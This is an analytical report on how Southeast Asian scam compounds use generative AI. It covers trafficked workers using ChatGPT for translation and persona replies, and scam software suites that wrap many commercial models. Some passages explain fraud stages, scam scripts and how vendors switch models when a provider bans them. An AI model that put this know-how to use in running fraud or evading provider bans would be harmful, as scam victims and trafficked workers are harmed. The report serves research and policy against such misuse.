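# How Scam Compounds Use Generative AI, and What Their Adoption Shows About the Spread of AI Misuse

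## What scam compounds are and how their work is organised

A scam compound is a guarded site that houses companies whose staff commit online fraud full time, many of them against their will. Most known compounds are in Southeast Asia, chiefly in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Their victims live all over the world and deal with the scammers mostly by chat. In the past few years, the companies have started using generative AI, which is software that produces text, pictures, speech or video on request. Their business was already very large. Koroleva's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (2026) reports that the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates 2025 losses to scams of all kinds in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. It is hard to judge how much AI changes the work without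 knowing how the work ran before.

### Sites, owners and workers

The largest compounds resemble small towns. In *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), survivors described sites of more than 500 acres with armed guards, barbed wire on the walls, and their own supermarkets, restaurants, casinos and brothels. Smaller operations fit into a hotel, a gated house or a single apartment. Some in Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, occupied entire floors of luxury towers, which an NPR reporter found deserted after police raids (*Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis*, 2026).

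No full count of scam compounds exists. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 500 suspected sites in the four countries, using open sources, undercover contacts on the messaging app Telegram, NGO reports and the accounts of trafficked workers. For Cambodia alone, *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown* (Associated Press, 2026) cites figures from the watchdog CyberScamMonitor of 182 confirmed locations and evidence of roughly 300. The number and location of compounds also change. Cambodia announced in September 2026 that it had dismantled all its larger compounds. In Myanmar, Kinetz (2025) put the number along the Thai border at around 30. Satellite images have since shown at least 25 new ones deep inside the country, according to *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026).

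The scam compound industry grew out of gambling. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese criminal groups put billions of dollars into casinos and hotels in Southeast Asia. When lockdowns kept gamblers away, many of the groups began using the buildings for online fraud, according to *Cyber Scamming Goes Global*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Today, a developer may build a compound and lease space in it to several companies, as Wu explained in *Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry* (2025). Often, the site's managers supply offices, food and lodging and secure protection from the local authorities, while the tenant companies commit the fraud.

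That protection takes different forms. AFP (2025) found that overlapping militias guard the centres in Myanmar. Gil's *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* describes a former scam centre in Manila, a few hundred metres from government offices, where investigators found a logbook listing politicians, municipal officials and police officers among the guests of its entertainment rooms. Some alleged operators are large businesses. The United States has imposed sanctions on people linked to Prince Holding Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and indicted its founder, Chen Zhi, over an alleged cryptocurrency scam.

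OHCHR cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the UN migration agency's figure for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos as up to 300,000. These numbers are rough, since about the same figure is a minimum in one estimate and a maximum in the other. Most workers are in their twenties and thirties. Many answered a fake job advertisement. A South Asian man whom Rainforest Journalism Fund calls Gavesh had lost his work in tourism to the pandemic and was living off day labour when he saw a Facebook post, in mid-2022, for English-speaking customer-service staff in Thailand. Others knew the job was illegal, but OHCHR found that most of these did not expect captivity and severe violence.

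Once workers are inside, companies typically take their passports and put them in debt by charging them for recruitment, food and lodging, and fining them for small offences. One insider told Gressel and colleagues of a bill for "breathing seaside air". Survivors told OHCHR of working 16 to 19 hours a day, being beaten, and being confined in dark rooms for days. Workers may have to pay a ransom to leave, and one family paid $40,000.

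### One case, from first message to last payment

Compounds run many kinds of fraud. Reuters' *Scammers' abandoned compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud* describes a visit to a compound in Cambodia where rooms were made up as Singaporean and Australian police offices, with scripts for love scams nearby. Romance baiting is the type that depends most on long conversation. The scammer builds affection or friendship by chat, then steers the victim to a fake investment. It is more commonly called pig butchering, a term Gressel and colleagues avoid because it dehumanises the victims. They divide the fraud into three stages: Hook (first contact), Line (building trust) and Sinker (taking the money). The composite case below draws on the accounts of several workers and targets.

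The Hook begins when a boss buys phone numbers and identity documents from data brokers. Low-level workers use them to open social media accounts and send messages in bulk. A common opening is a message that seems meant for someone else. Faux (2023), writing for Bloomberg, received one from a "Vicky" who was looking for a "David". When he told her she had the wrong number, she apologised and asked whether they could be friends instead. If the target replies, the worker uses the first few conversations to find out their age, job, city, family, daily schedule and investment experience, among other things. The team then drops people who have little money or persistent doubts. The worker moves the rest to an encrypted app, where the dating or social media platform's own checks don't apply.

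In the Line stage, a low-level worker, or several sharing one persona, writes to the target every day. One survivor from Myawaddy, a Myanmar town on the Thai border, posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The team chose that industry because most men would not ask about the details and because it suggested that the woman didn't need anyone's money. The playbook includes caring messages that are also commands, such as telling the target to put down the phone and eat. The worker brings up investment gradually, perhaps by having the persona break off to take a call from a "client". One victim told the researchers about refusing for a long time. The scammer praised the victim's caution, apologised for any discomfort and finally asked for help managing his own account.

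Gressel and colleagues say this stage lasts weeks or months, but it can be far shorter. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, told Kinetz he had four days to make each victim fall in love with "Ella", a 28-year-old Singaporean. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people.

Once the victim has agreed to invest, or the relationship looks stable, the worker passes the account to a manager or another team. The victim presumably notices little, since the name and chat history stay the same. One worker who handed over accounts did not know how the other team took the money.

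Senior operators run the Sinker, in which they bring the victim onto a fraudulent trading site. These sites can be cheap. A Chinese worker held in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, had heard that a copy sold online for a little over $200. The site displays early gains, and the operators often let the victim withdraw some real money as proof. They then press the victim to deposit larger sums by a deadline. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the operators claim that a fee is due, the account is frozen or the system has an error, and use this as a pretext to demand another payment. The scam ends when the victim has no money left or stops answering. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

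Gressel and colleagues write in their main text that the handover runs through all 145 insider accounts, but in an appendix that 127 of the 145 (88%) reported systematic hand-offs. The exact point of handover seems to vary. A former security guard whom PCIJ (2025), a Philippine investigative newsroom, calls "Jaclyn" introduced her victims to the fake investment platform herself.

### What the insiders reported

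Much of what outsiders know about this division of labour comes from that one study. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five scam victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking. The other 30 held higher positions or specialist roles, including team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders through NGOs, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and the victims through a Chinese peer-support group. For safety, they took notes during and just after each interview instead of recording it. Two researchers then independently sorted a shared subset of the interviews by theme and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

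The sample is unusually large for such a closed industry, but it is not random. The researchers interviewed only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to talk, so workers still under guard are largely missing. The interviews are good evidence of how the work is done, but weaker evidence of how common any practice is across the industry.

The study's most quoted figure, that 87% of staff do Hook and Line work, comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The researchers mapped who did what there, using floor plans that trafficked workers had sketched and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. About 260 people did Hook and Line work. The remaining 13% covered overall management, money laundering and the technical systems as well as the Sinker, so fewer than 13% of the staff took victims' money. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 87% of "scam labor"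 in general, which is too broad a claim to make from one division in one country. A company that specialises in fake police calls, for example, may well divide its staff differently. Another insider described a company of about 100 people in teams of twelve, where every newcomer went from training to the "customer attracting" team. That account is consistent with most staff doing Hook and Line work, but it doesn't confirm the percentage.

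### Why AI was easy to add

Scam compounds were operating well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Trapped in Myanmar's Cyber-Scam Factories* (2024) describes a man who travelled to Laukkai, a scam hub on Myanmar's border with China, in October 2021. VOD, a Cambodian news outlet that the government shut down in February 2023, received a leak of about 14,000 messages from scam operations' group chats, in which staff discussed runaway workers, fake investment documents and victims' desperation. The playbooks that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues are undated, but compounds had reasons to use them before generative AI.

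Scam compounds use scripts because their workers are deceived and frightened people, few of whom have ever sold anything, who can't be relied on to win over targets unaided. A Malaysian worker in Myawaddy recalled being given dialogues to copy and paste, and being trained to give the target "emotional value". Such material makes new workers useful quickly and lets one worker take over a chat from another.

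The company divides the work into stages because of cost. Building trust takes many hours, so the company screens out poor prospects early and assigns its cheapest workers to build trust with the rest. The Sinker is short, and a mistake there wastes all the earlier work, so the company assigns it to its most skilled people.

Compounds measure the output of forced workers because people who do not want to be there will not push themselves. Survivors report widely different quotas. A Bangladeshi man had to sign an 18-month contract to bring in $200,000, or about $11,000 a month, while a Thai worker told OHCHR of a target of $9,500 a day. Jaclyn's team of ten had to make at least ₱20 million a month, roughly $340,000. The team missed the target, and the managers made them run laps in the midday sun. Sometimes the managers beat Jaclyn with a pipe. The quotas vary so much that they can hardly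 all be forecasts of what a worker can bring in, and some probably served mainly as grounds for fines and punishment.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text in reply to text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A worker who already pastes lines from a playbook can paste them from a chatbot instead, while the quota, the team leader and the rest of the job, including the handover, stay the same. Workers were doing this by late 2024, and all 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. A company with programmers can also use an API, the paid connection through which other software sends requests to an AI model, so that the model's text appears inside the company's own chat program. Workers can use AI on the rare video call too. Face swap software replaces a person's face with another in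 a picture or live video, which lets whoever is at the desk appear as the persona.

Gressel and colleagues argue that the same features, scripted text and clean hand-offs, would let the syndicates automate most of the work. That is a larger step than giving each worker a chatbot, and they acknowledge it may not happen, because the existing model is highly profitable and the syndicates may be unable to reorganise quickly.

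A company doesn't have to build its own tools, either. Scam operations buy software, stolen data and money laundering on guarantee marketplaces, Telegram-based markets that hold the buyer's payment in escrow until the seller delivers. CSIS describes a wider underground trade in which malware that steals passwords and other personal data sells for as little as $50 to $250. A company that already bought ready-made identities and trading sites could get its AI the same way.

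## Translation, scripts and personas written with chatbots

Most chat workers who use AI copy and paste between two windows, one with the target's conversation and the other with a chatbot, usually ChatGPT. Because every message passes through the worker, it is fairly easy to tell what the chatbot contributes and what the worker still does.

### One reply, step by step

OpenAI can see what users type into ChatGPT, and it publishes descriptions of some of the accounts it bans. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, whose users were running a romance-baiting scam. The scammers mostly wrote in Chinese, but their targets read Japanese or English. Many of the targets seemed to be men over 40, often in medical jobs, and the scammers tended to approach them by commenting on posts about golf.

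One of these men might write in Japanese that he played badly on Sunday and ask the woman he thinks he is talking to for a photo. The worker, who can't read Japanese, would paste the message into ChatGPT and ask for a Chinese translation. Translation into or out of Chinese was these accounts' most common request, though Google Translate could have done it years earlier.

The worker now has to decide what to do about the photo. The man may be growing fond of the woman, or he may be checking that she exists. In the Cambodian case, the scammers made excuses. An insider told Gressel and colleagues that another company had a "materials team". If the persona was supposed to be at the beach, the team could immediately send over a beach photo, sometimes AI-generated. The worker's choice depends on the company's playbook and on a guess about the man's mood.

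The worker can either draft the reply or have the chatbot write it. A worker who drafts it, in Chinese or rough English, has the chatbot translate it or rewrite it in a particular style, such as "upper-class professional", an example from Gressel and colleagues. Otherwise, the worker pastes in the man's last few messages, or the whole chat, and asks for a finished reply. The prompt then also has to describe the persona. Some of the Cambodian accounts supplied the woman's name, education, job, location and hobbies, usually adding that she dabbled in online investment, and asked for a tone such as that of a flirty young woman.

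The chatbot returns fluent text in roughly the right tone, consistent with whatever the worker pasted in, but it has little other information. If a colleague on the previous shift told the man that the persona hates golf, and the worker leaves that out, the draft may well have her ask him for a golf lesson.

The last step is to check the draft and send it. Workers probably vary a great deal in how much they check. "It is all ChatGPT now," one insider told the researchers. This person spoke no English and preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. A worker like that can translate the draft back to see roughly what it means but can't tell whether it sounds American, so the target will be the first person to notice if it doesn't.

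The worker and the team leader decide when to move from one stage of the scam to the next. In the Cambodian case, the scammers used ChatGPT to write or translate text for every stage, including boasts about money made on the advice of a relative in finance. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that they let it decide when to move on.

### How common each use is

OpenAI knows only about the accounts it catches, so its reports can't show how many workers use chatbots this way. Interviews by Gressel and colleagues give a better indication. All 34 insiders they asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. The researchers asked about AI from late 2024 on, according to the main text, or from mid-2024, according to a table caption. Workers went through weeks of training and then followed a standard copy-and-paste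 routine, so in these compounds using chatbots was company procedure rather than the initiative of a few resourceful workers.

The researchers called a practice "routine" if at least 75% of the interviewees (26 or more) reported it and "emerging" if fewer than 35% (11 or fewer) did. They did not give an exact percentage for each use because, with so few people, it would have looked more precise than it was.

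Workers routinely used chatbots to polish the tone and fluency of rough drafts, to translate, and to draft replies from the chat history. The languages included Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Gressel and colleagues describe the results as native-level, but they did not test any of the translations. The workers who depend most on the translations are also the least able to judge their quality.

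The emerging uses were more like experiments. Some workers described chatbots that wrote many variations of the "wrong number" opening, so that targets did not all get the same message. Some managers collected prompts that had worked well, such as a request to translate into Spanish in a warm and affectionate tone, and gave them to staff. In small trials, individual workers each used a chatbot to answer several victims at once.

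These labels count people, not companies, so if ten of the 34 came from the same compound, one manager's order would be counted ten times. The "emerging" label covers anything with up to 11 mentions, and it may understate the trials, because a company's programmers would know about those before the people at the desks did. The evidence for the routine uses is stronger, because 26 people is a large number even with some double counting.

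AI is also used to write scripts before workers start typing. A supervisor told one insider that the work was much easier now that AI wrote the scripts, which had become more nuanced and convincing. An AI specialist at a syndicate told the researchers much the same in November 2024. The first account is second-hand and the second comes from someone whose job was to make the technology work, so neither is good evidence that the scripts persuade more people. The accounts do show that some workers were pasting in lines that a chatbot had written for the whole team.

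The insiders also reported strict instructions not to use Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance. This rule must be inconvenient for the Chinese-led groups that run many of the compounds, and it pushes them towards American AI providers, which ban scammers when they find them. Presumably the bosses would rather lose an account than leave a record that Chinese police might obtain. Kinetz found that the makers of the software that compounds buy had also built it chiefly on American models, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, though perhaps for different reasons.

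### Sounding like a Texan

A worker who speaks the target's language has less need of a translator, but may still not know how a Texan rancher talks. Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old from Kenya, where English is an official language, used ChatGPT mainly for help with this kind of local speech. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) carries the account he gave Reuters.

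Okindo was supporting his family and struggling to find work when a recruitment agency promised him a customer-service job in Bangkok. He had never been abroad. He says that kidnappers seized him at the airport and took him to KK Park, a fortified complex in Myanmar, where he spent four months. He worked at a desktop computer in a large room with hundreds of other forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT.

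Okindo targeted American estate agents, whom he found through their advertisements on property websites such as Zillow. Estate agents expect strangers with money to write to them, which may be why the company chose them. He posed as a wealthy investor, such as a cattle rancher from Texas or a soybean producer from Alabama, who had made money from cryptocurrency. ChatGPT helped him use local expressions. "You need to feel familiar," he told Reuters, explaining that an agent who noticed one mistake would know it was a scam.

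The agents also asked questions, some about cryptocurrency and others about the housing market in a particular part of the United States. Okindo copied their questions into ChatGPT and used the results to write credible answers. A printed playbook can't do this, because nobody can write out in advance what a soybean farmer would think of house prices in every American town. The bosses still provided a script that set out a week day by day, including when to discuss properties and when to bring up cryptocurrency. Okindo used the chatbot to fill in the conversation between those points. He also used it to improvise new approaches, and he said some of them worked even on people who had lost money to fraud before.

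The company expected Okindo to keep at least ten conversations going and to get at least two agents a day to deposit money. He approached dozens of agents a week, so he could meet the deposit target only if a large share of them paid. Workers who fell short faced beatings and shocks from electric batons. Okindo got out in April 2025, after Thailand cut off electricity to KK Park and other compounds, which forced his captors to release some workers.

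Reuters could not independently verify the full details of this account. HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group that helped to rescue him, confirmed that he was one of several Kenyans who had left scam compounds that year, and the outline of his story matched what about a dozen other forced labourers had told Reuters. This is decent evidence that he was held captive and did this kind of work, but only his own account supports his claims about how well ChatGPT's suggestions worked on the targets.

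OpenAI would not comment on his case in detail, but said its model refuses requests that break its anti-fraud rules and its investigators cut off people who abuse it. A question about house prices in Alabama, however, breaks no rule and reads the same whether a scammer or a buyer asks it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges this problem and places requests such as translation in a "gray zone" where they could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

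Reuters also spoke to a Burmese man who had to work as a scammer in another compound in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. He specialised in romance scams. He said ChatGPT let him court dozens of targets at once with poems and flirtatious messages, and that its writing made victims trust him and his colleagues more.

### Invented experts, staged crowds and office work

Some operations have had ChatGPT invent the people it impersonates, as well as write their replies. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of fictitious investment experts and of employees at fictitious trading firms. The scammers then asked for social media messages in these characters' voices. When a target wrote back, they often pasted the message into ChatGPT and told it to continue as the expert, the same routine as with the golfer.

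A second network, also probably in Cambodia, faked group chats about investing. It sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, including one belonging to an OpenAI investigator, inviting people to join WhatsApp groups with names like that of a legitimate investment firm. Anyone who joined soon saw half a dozen accounts discussing investment. One posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying confidence and experience. The scammers had made up the entire conversation and used ChatGPT to translate it from Chinese in a single block. Eventually the supposed expert would suggest that the newcomer invest too.

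A staged group presumably takes less work to run than a courtship, since one script can serve everybody who joins and no worker has to answer until a target speaks up. Translating the whole script at once also helps, because the chatbot then has the context of who is replying to whom. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the operators used ChatGPT again to write messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. Cambodian operations had also begun asking for text without a punctuation mark that many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

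Most of the scammers' requests that OpenAI saw were for simple tasks such as translation, and some had nothing to do with victims. A scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft internal announcements, manage its accounts and allocate desks and dormitory places. Some of its operators asked about the criminal penalties for online scamming.

More recent cases show the office work in greater detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border, that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake police scams. Its users had ChatGPT write messages to victims and make images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. They also used it to keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, translate discussions about visa overstays, and create advertisements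 for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and a work permit. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, which suggests that some workers may have been unable to leave.

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another Cambodian network, which used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. The network also used it to write daily reports on each victim, including an estimate of how much the final extraction should bring in, which the scammers called the "kill" value. At least one user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

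For comparison, OpenAI's October 2025 findings include an investment scam that very probably came from Nigeria. Its operators asked ChatGPT for advice as well as text, including step-by-step guidance on using social media advertisements to reach wealthy people in Latin America, hiding their location and avoiding the platforms' restrictions. They also directed it to a platform's public terms of service and asked it to check a proposed advertisement against them. A smaller group would have more reason to ask a chatbot for this help than a large compound, which may have marketing staff who already know such things. However, OpenAI does not say how large the Nigerian group was.

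### Whether AI changed the playbook

OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that most of the scam activity it had disrupted added AI to existing methods rather than building new ones around it. It said every scam operation it had banned that year had used AI mainly to work faster and at larger scale.

OpenAI's finding that its product adds little that is new fits the scams themselves well. The golf network moved from public comments to private chat, romance, investment and invented fees, the order earlier news reports had described. Okindo's bosses decided what would happen on each day of the week. A staged investment group needs a good script and several phones, and a competent human translator could have done the rest. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this finding, but the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed did not, and they ranked the same everyday uses highest.

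When Gavesh answered a Facebook advertisement in mid-2022, the recruiters wanted English speakers. By the time of the later interviews, a person with no English could do the job. Other Cambodian cases also suggest that scammers can work in languages they don't speak. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that mainly translated short messages between Urdu and English for a task scam, which offers victims a well-paid online job but requires them to put in money before collecting any wages. In a separate task scam, OpenAI found that Chinese-speaking users, probably in Cambodia, had generated messages from supposed employers in businesses ranging from stock trading to scooter rental.

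Chatbots change who can run these scams and in which countries, but the methods stay the same. Older translation software already did some of what chatbots do for compounds. Chatbots add control over tone and the ability to answer in character, though how much this helps is hard to measure. In the golf case, some targets called out the scam or told the scammer to leave them alone, and some public posts got no response. Other conversations mentioned individual transactions worth thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone had paid.

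The clearest exception to the October conclusion is the network with the "kill" reports, which OpenAI described in February 2026. It placed social media advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, and OpenAI thought these targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded. An automated chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist talked to the men who clicked, then sent them to Telegram, where human workers joined in. OpenAI called this combination unusual. The later stages were familiar, as the men were handed over to a "mentor" who pressed for one payment after another. Another network in the same report posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to scams. Its users most often just asked ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes into "American English" or the style of a lawyer.

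Copying and pasting also limits how many people one worker can message. Okindo had to keep at least ten conversations going. Koorimannil, the man behind "Ella", used software with built-in AI models. He had more than 100 conversations on a typical shift and targeted people in at least 17 countries within a month. The two jobs differed in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the software, but not having to copy every message between windows must have helped him.

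## Software suites that build commercial AI models into scam work

The program on Koorimannil's computer was KT Smart Translation, a scam software suite. Scam operations buy these suites ready-made, with messaging, translation and AI models combined in one product. The program fetches translations and suggested replies from models made by OpenAI, Google and others and shows them next to the chat, so the worker no longer needs a second window.

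### From the AI provider to the worker

A software vendor opens an API account with an AI provider such as OpenAI and builds the provider's model into its own program. The vendor then sells the program to a company in a compound, which gives it to workers.

Suppose a pastry chef in Turkey writes to "Ella" that he is tired after a long day. The program sends his message to a translation model, along with a key that identifies the customer to bill. The translation appears on the scam worker's screen a moment later. The program has the worker's reply translated into Turkish the same way, and the chef receives it in an ordinary chat app.

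The provider can see the text, the time, the number of requests and whatever name and payment details the vendor gave. It can't see who is typing or, if the vendor passes all requests through its own servers, where the worker is. A Turkish sentence about being tired looks the same whether or not it comes from a scam chat. A request for a suggested reply reveals more, because the persona's description and part of the chat may go with it. Even then, the provider learns less than OpenAI does when scammers use ChatGPT directly and discuss their work there. OpenAI could estimate from such discussions that the network around Poipet may have dealt with hundreds of targets.

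The compound's managers can read their workers' chats but do not deal with the AI provider. The workers may see only a button marked "translate". Only the vendor deals with both the provider and the compound, and it may know its customer only by a Telegram name and a cryptocurrency wallet.

### How investigators examined the software

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, and Kinetz, the Associated Press reporter who told Koorimannil's story, studied two of these vendors. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) reports the results. The investigators first interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines about the software they used, which led them to KT and 007TG. The 007TG website recommended a suite of 13 products, some its own and some from affiliates.

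They then downloaded KT Smart Translation and CloudSeven, a 007TG product for monitoring staff. Both use Electron, a free framework for desktop programs that packs their local code into an archive file. The investigators unpacked the archives and looked for the AI models that the code could call. The code of SCRM Champion, 007TG's messaging product, was encrypted, so they relied on its help pages, which listed the APIs it used, and on a 2024 advertisement for a freelance engineer to build it, posted anonymously by someone apparently connected with 007TG.

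Code that can call a model doesn't show that anyone ever called it, and the investigators couldn't see what happened on the vendors' own servers. The evidence is even weaker for one of KT's chatbots, which said it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 when the investigators asked it in a trial version. Chatbots are often wrong about which model they run on, and a vendor can instruct one to name a better-known model.

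### What KT does

KT stands for Kongtian Intelligent Customer Acquisition. Workers can use it to log in to accounts on 14 platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and the Vietnamese app Zalo, and to translate chats with Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT or the South Korean service Papago. Together, the four services cover more than 100 languages.

Four chatbots are also available during a conversation. One searches the web, one is Google's Gemini, one takes bug reports, and the fourth, which identified itself as GPT-4, is for role play. The user gives the role-play bot information about a profession, and it suggests replies that someone in that profession might write. It also saves the information for later use. This should make it easier to stay in character than with ordinary ChatGPT, where a worker may have to describe the persona again in each new chat.

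All four bots answer in Chinese by default, even when the question is in another language. Di Girolamo infers that KT's developers were Chinese speakers who expected mostly Chinese-speaking users. The program's menu languages suggest a more mixed group of users. They include Burmese, Nepali, Sinhala, Amharic, Oromo and Mizo, which is spoken in north-east India near the Myanmar border. A compound with workers from India and Ethiopia would have an obvious use for these menus, while it is hard to see why a Chinese exporter would need marketing software in Mizo.

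Koorimannil worked at Tai Chang, a compound in Myanmar. The compound lies in territory held by the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, an armed group that the US Treasury sanctioned in November 2025 for supporting scam centres, according to Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. The investigation, conducted with the PBS documentary series FRONTLINE, drew on tens of thousands of leaked files and on interviews with 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers. Koorimannil smuggled out his own records, which show that he targeted some 50,000 people in one month.

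That is about 1,700 people a day, far more than he chatted with on a typical shift, even with dozens of profiles open at once. Most of the 50,000 must have got only an opening message or two. Sending openings in bulk doesn't require a language model, so the 50,000 figure is a poor measure of what AI added. It also doesn't show how many people paid.

The variety of people Koorimannil wrote to is better evidence. His "clients" included a tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a port officer in Argentina and a dairy farmer in Georgia. His native language is Malayalam, which is spoken in southern India. A company could hardly have hired speakers of all his clients' languages, and software like KT made that unnecessary.

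### Automatic replies in SCRM Champion

"SCRM" is probably short for "social customer relationship management", software that sales departments use to keep track of customers. SCRM Champion brought accounts from 15 platforms, including WhatsApp, LINE, Telegram and Instagram, into a single dashboard. An AI assistant wrote automatic replies and suggested follow-up messages.

The assistant reached OpenAI's models either directly through OpenAI's API or through Dify, a platform for building applications that use language models. With Dify, a developer can set up a series of steps that run as one request and choose a different model for each step. When a target writes in Spanish, for example, one model might translate the message, a second might draft an answer and a third might translate the answer into Spanish. Dify can also filter data before it leaves the vendor's system, so a vendor could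 limit what an AI provider sees. Because of the encryption, Di Girolamo could not establish which of these features SCRM Champion used, or which models it called.

The 2024 advertisement lists the features the vendor wanted, though the engineers may have delivered less. The program was to translate text and voice messages automatically and pictures with one click, using services such as ChatGPT, Google, DeepL, Microsoft and the Chinese companies iFlytek and Youdao. It was also to translate messages back into the original language, presumably so that the user could check them, which a worker using ChatGPT directly has to do by hand. The vendor also wanted a way to send a draft to human "customer service" staff, who would confirm the translation before the target saw it, so the people planning the product did not fully trust machine translation at the time. Users were also to be able to share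 leads and see whether a colleague had already contacted a target.

"Automatic replies" could mean anything from a holding message to a chatbot that carries on a courtship for days. SCRM Champion's marketing described automatic transfers and follow-ups with customers, which would suit the handover from one scammer to the next. This marketing is not evidence that a compound let the assistant run a conversation without a worker.

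### Monitoring the workers

The same software lets managers watch their staff. KT records the chats, and a manager can have them translated into Chinese at any time. A Chinese-speaking supervisor can therefore check, without an interpreter, whether a worker writing in Turkish is following the playbook. Presumably the supervisor could also see whether the worker had warned a target or asked for help.

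007TG sold CloudSeven as an office monitoring system. It let employers view workers' desktops remotely, take random screenshots, log working hours and receive AI-generated reports on each worker's behaviour. SCRM Champion also produced performance reports and offered sentiment analysis, which labels the emotional tone of messages and tracks how it changes. A manager could see whether a target was warming to the persona or losing interest. Di Girolamo thinks managers might use such reports to judge whether workers were on course to meet their quotas.

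It is unclear how much of CloudSeven's monitoring depended on AI. According to the body of the C4ADS study, the monitoring ran in a separate program file, and the investigators could not determine which AI models, if any, that file used. The claim that AI wrote the reports on employees therefore comes from 007TG's own marketing. The study's summary nevertheless links those reports to the more than 20 models in CloudSeven's code, and it describes the sentiment analysis as if that were part of CloudSeven too.

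AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, summarises the account of Koorimannil, a worker whose performance KT monitored while he used it. He said he was beaten for poor results and later paid 500,000 rupees, about $5,300, for his release. Supervisors with electric batons still walked between the desks at Tai Chang, so the software added to the older methods of control rather than replacing them.

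### Switching models when a provider cuts off access

CloudSeven's code could connect to OpenAI's models, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and DeepSeek, Qwen, Doubao and others from China. It could also connect to companies that run other developers' models for a fee, such as Fireworks and Silicon Cloud. For each one, the code contains a wrapper, a short piece of software that puts CloudSeven's request into the format the model requires and converts the response back, so the rest of the program works the same way whichever model is used. Users could also choose a version, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3 Opus.

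Di Girolamo points out that scammers who lose access to one model can then easily switch to another. A worker whose ChatGPT account is banned has to get a new one and loses the old chats. But if OpenAI closes a vendor's account, the vendor can switch models by changing a setting, and workers in every compound that bought the program carry on, perhaps without noticing. The vendor needs a working account with a second provider, and its instructions may work less well at first because it wrote them for a different model, but neither is much of an obstacle.

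Some of the models on the list, including Llama and several of the Chinese ones, can also be downloaded. A vendor could run one of these on rented computers, and the developer couldn't cut off access by closing an account. The vendor might have to use a weaker model, but translating small talk doesn't require the best one.

This limits what a single provider can achieve with bans. Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* reports that, after the journalists shared their findings, OpenAI banned three accounts that had supported online scams. A ban like this would probably interrupt a vendor with wrappers like CloudSeven's only briefly. The interruption would be longer if several providers banned the same vendor at once, or if identity checks on API customers, which Di Girolamo recommends, made new accounts hard to get.

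The wrappers don't show that 007TG expected to be banned, since ordinary software companies also connect to several models in case prices change or services break down. A developer can get a long list of connections by adding one ready-made component, so the list may not reflect what compounds used. The treatment of Chinese models also raises doubt, because the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had strict orders to avoid them, yet CloudSeven's code supports many. Either 007TG's customers were less wary of Chinese models or nobody chose the list with scammers in mind.

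### Who bought the tools

Both vendors described their products as *chuhai* ("going overseas") tools, a term Chinese businesses use for selling abroad. A legitimate exporter may well want translated chats, several social media accounts on one screen and reports on sales staff performance. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* describes the software as having both legitimate and illegitimate uses. CloudSeven also recorded employees' commuting time, which would matter to an ordinary office but hardly to a compound whose workers cannot leave.

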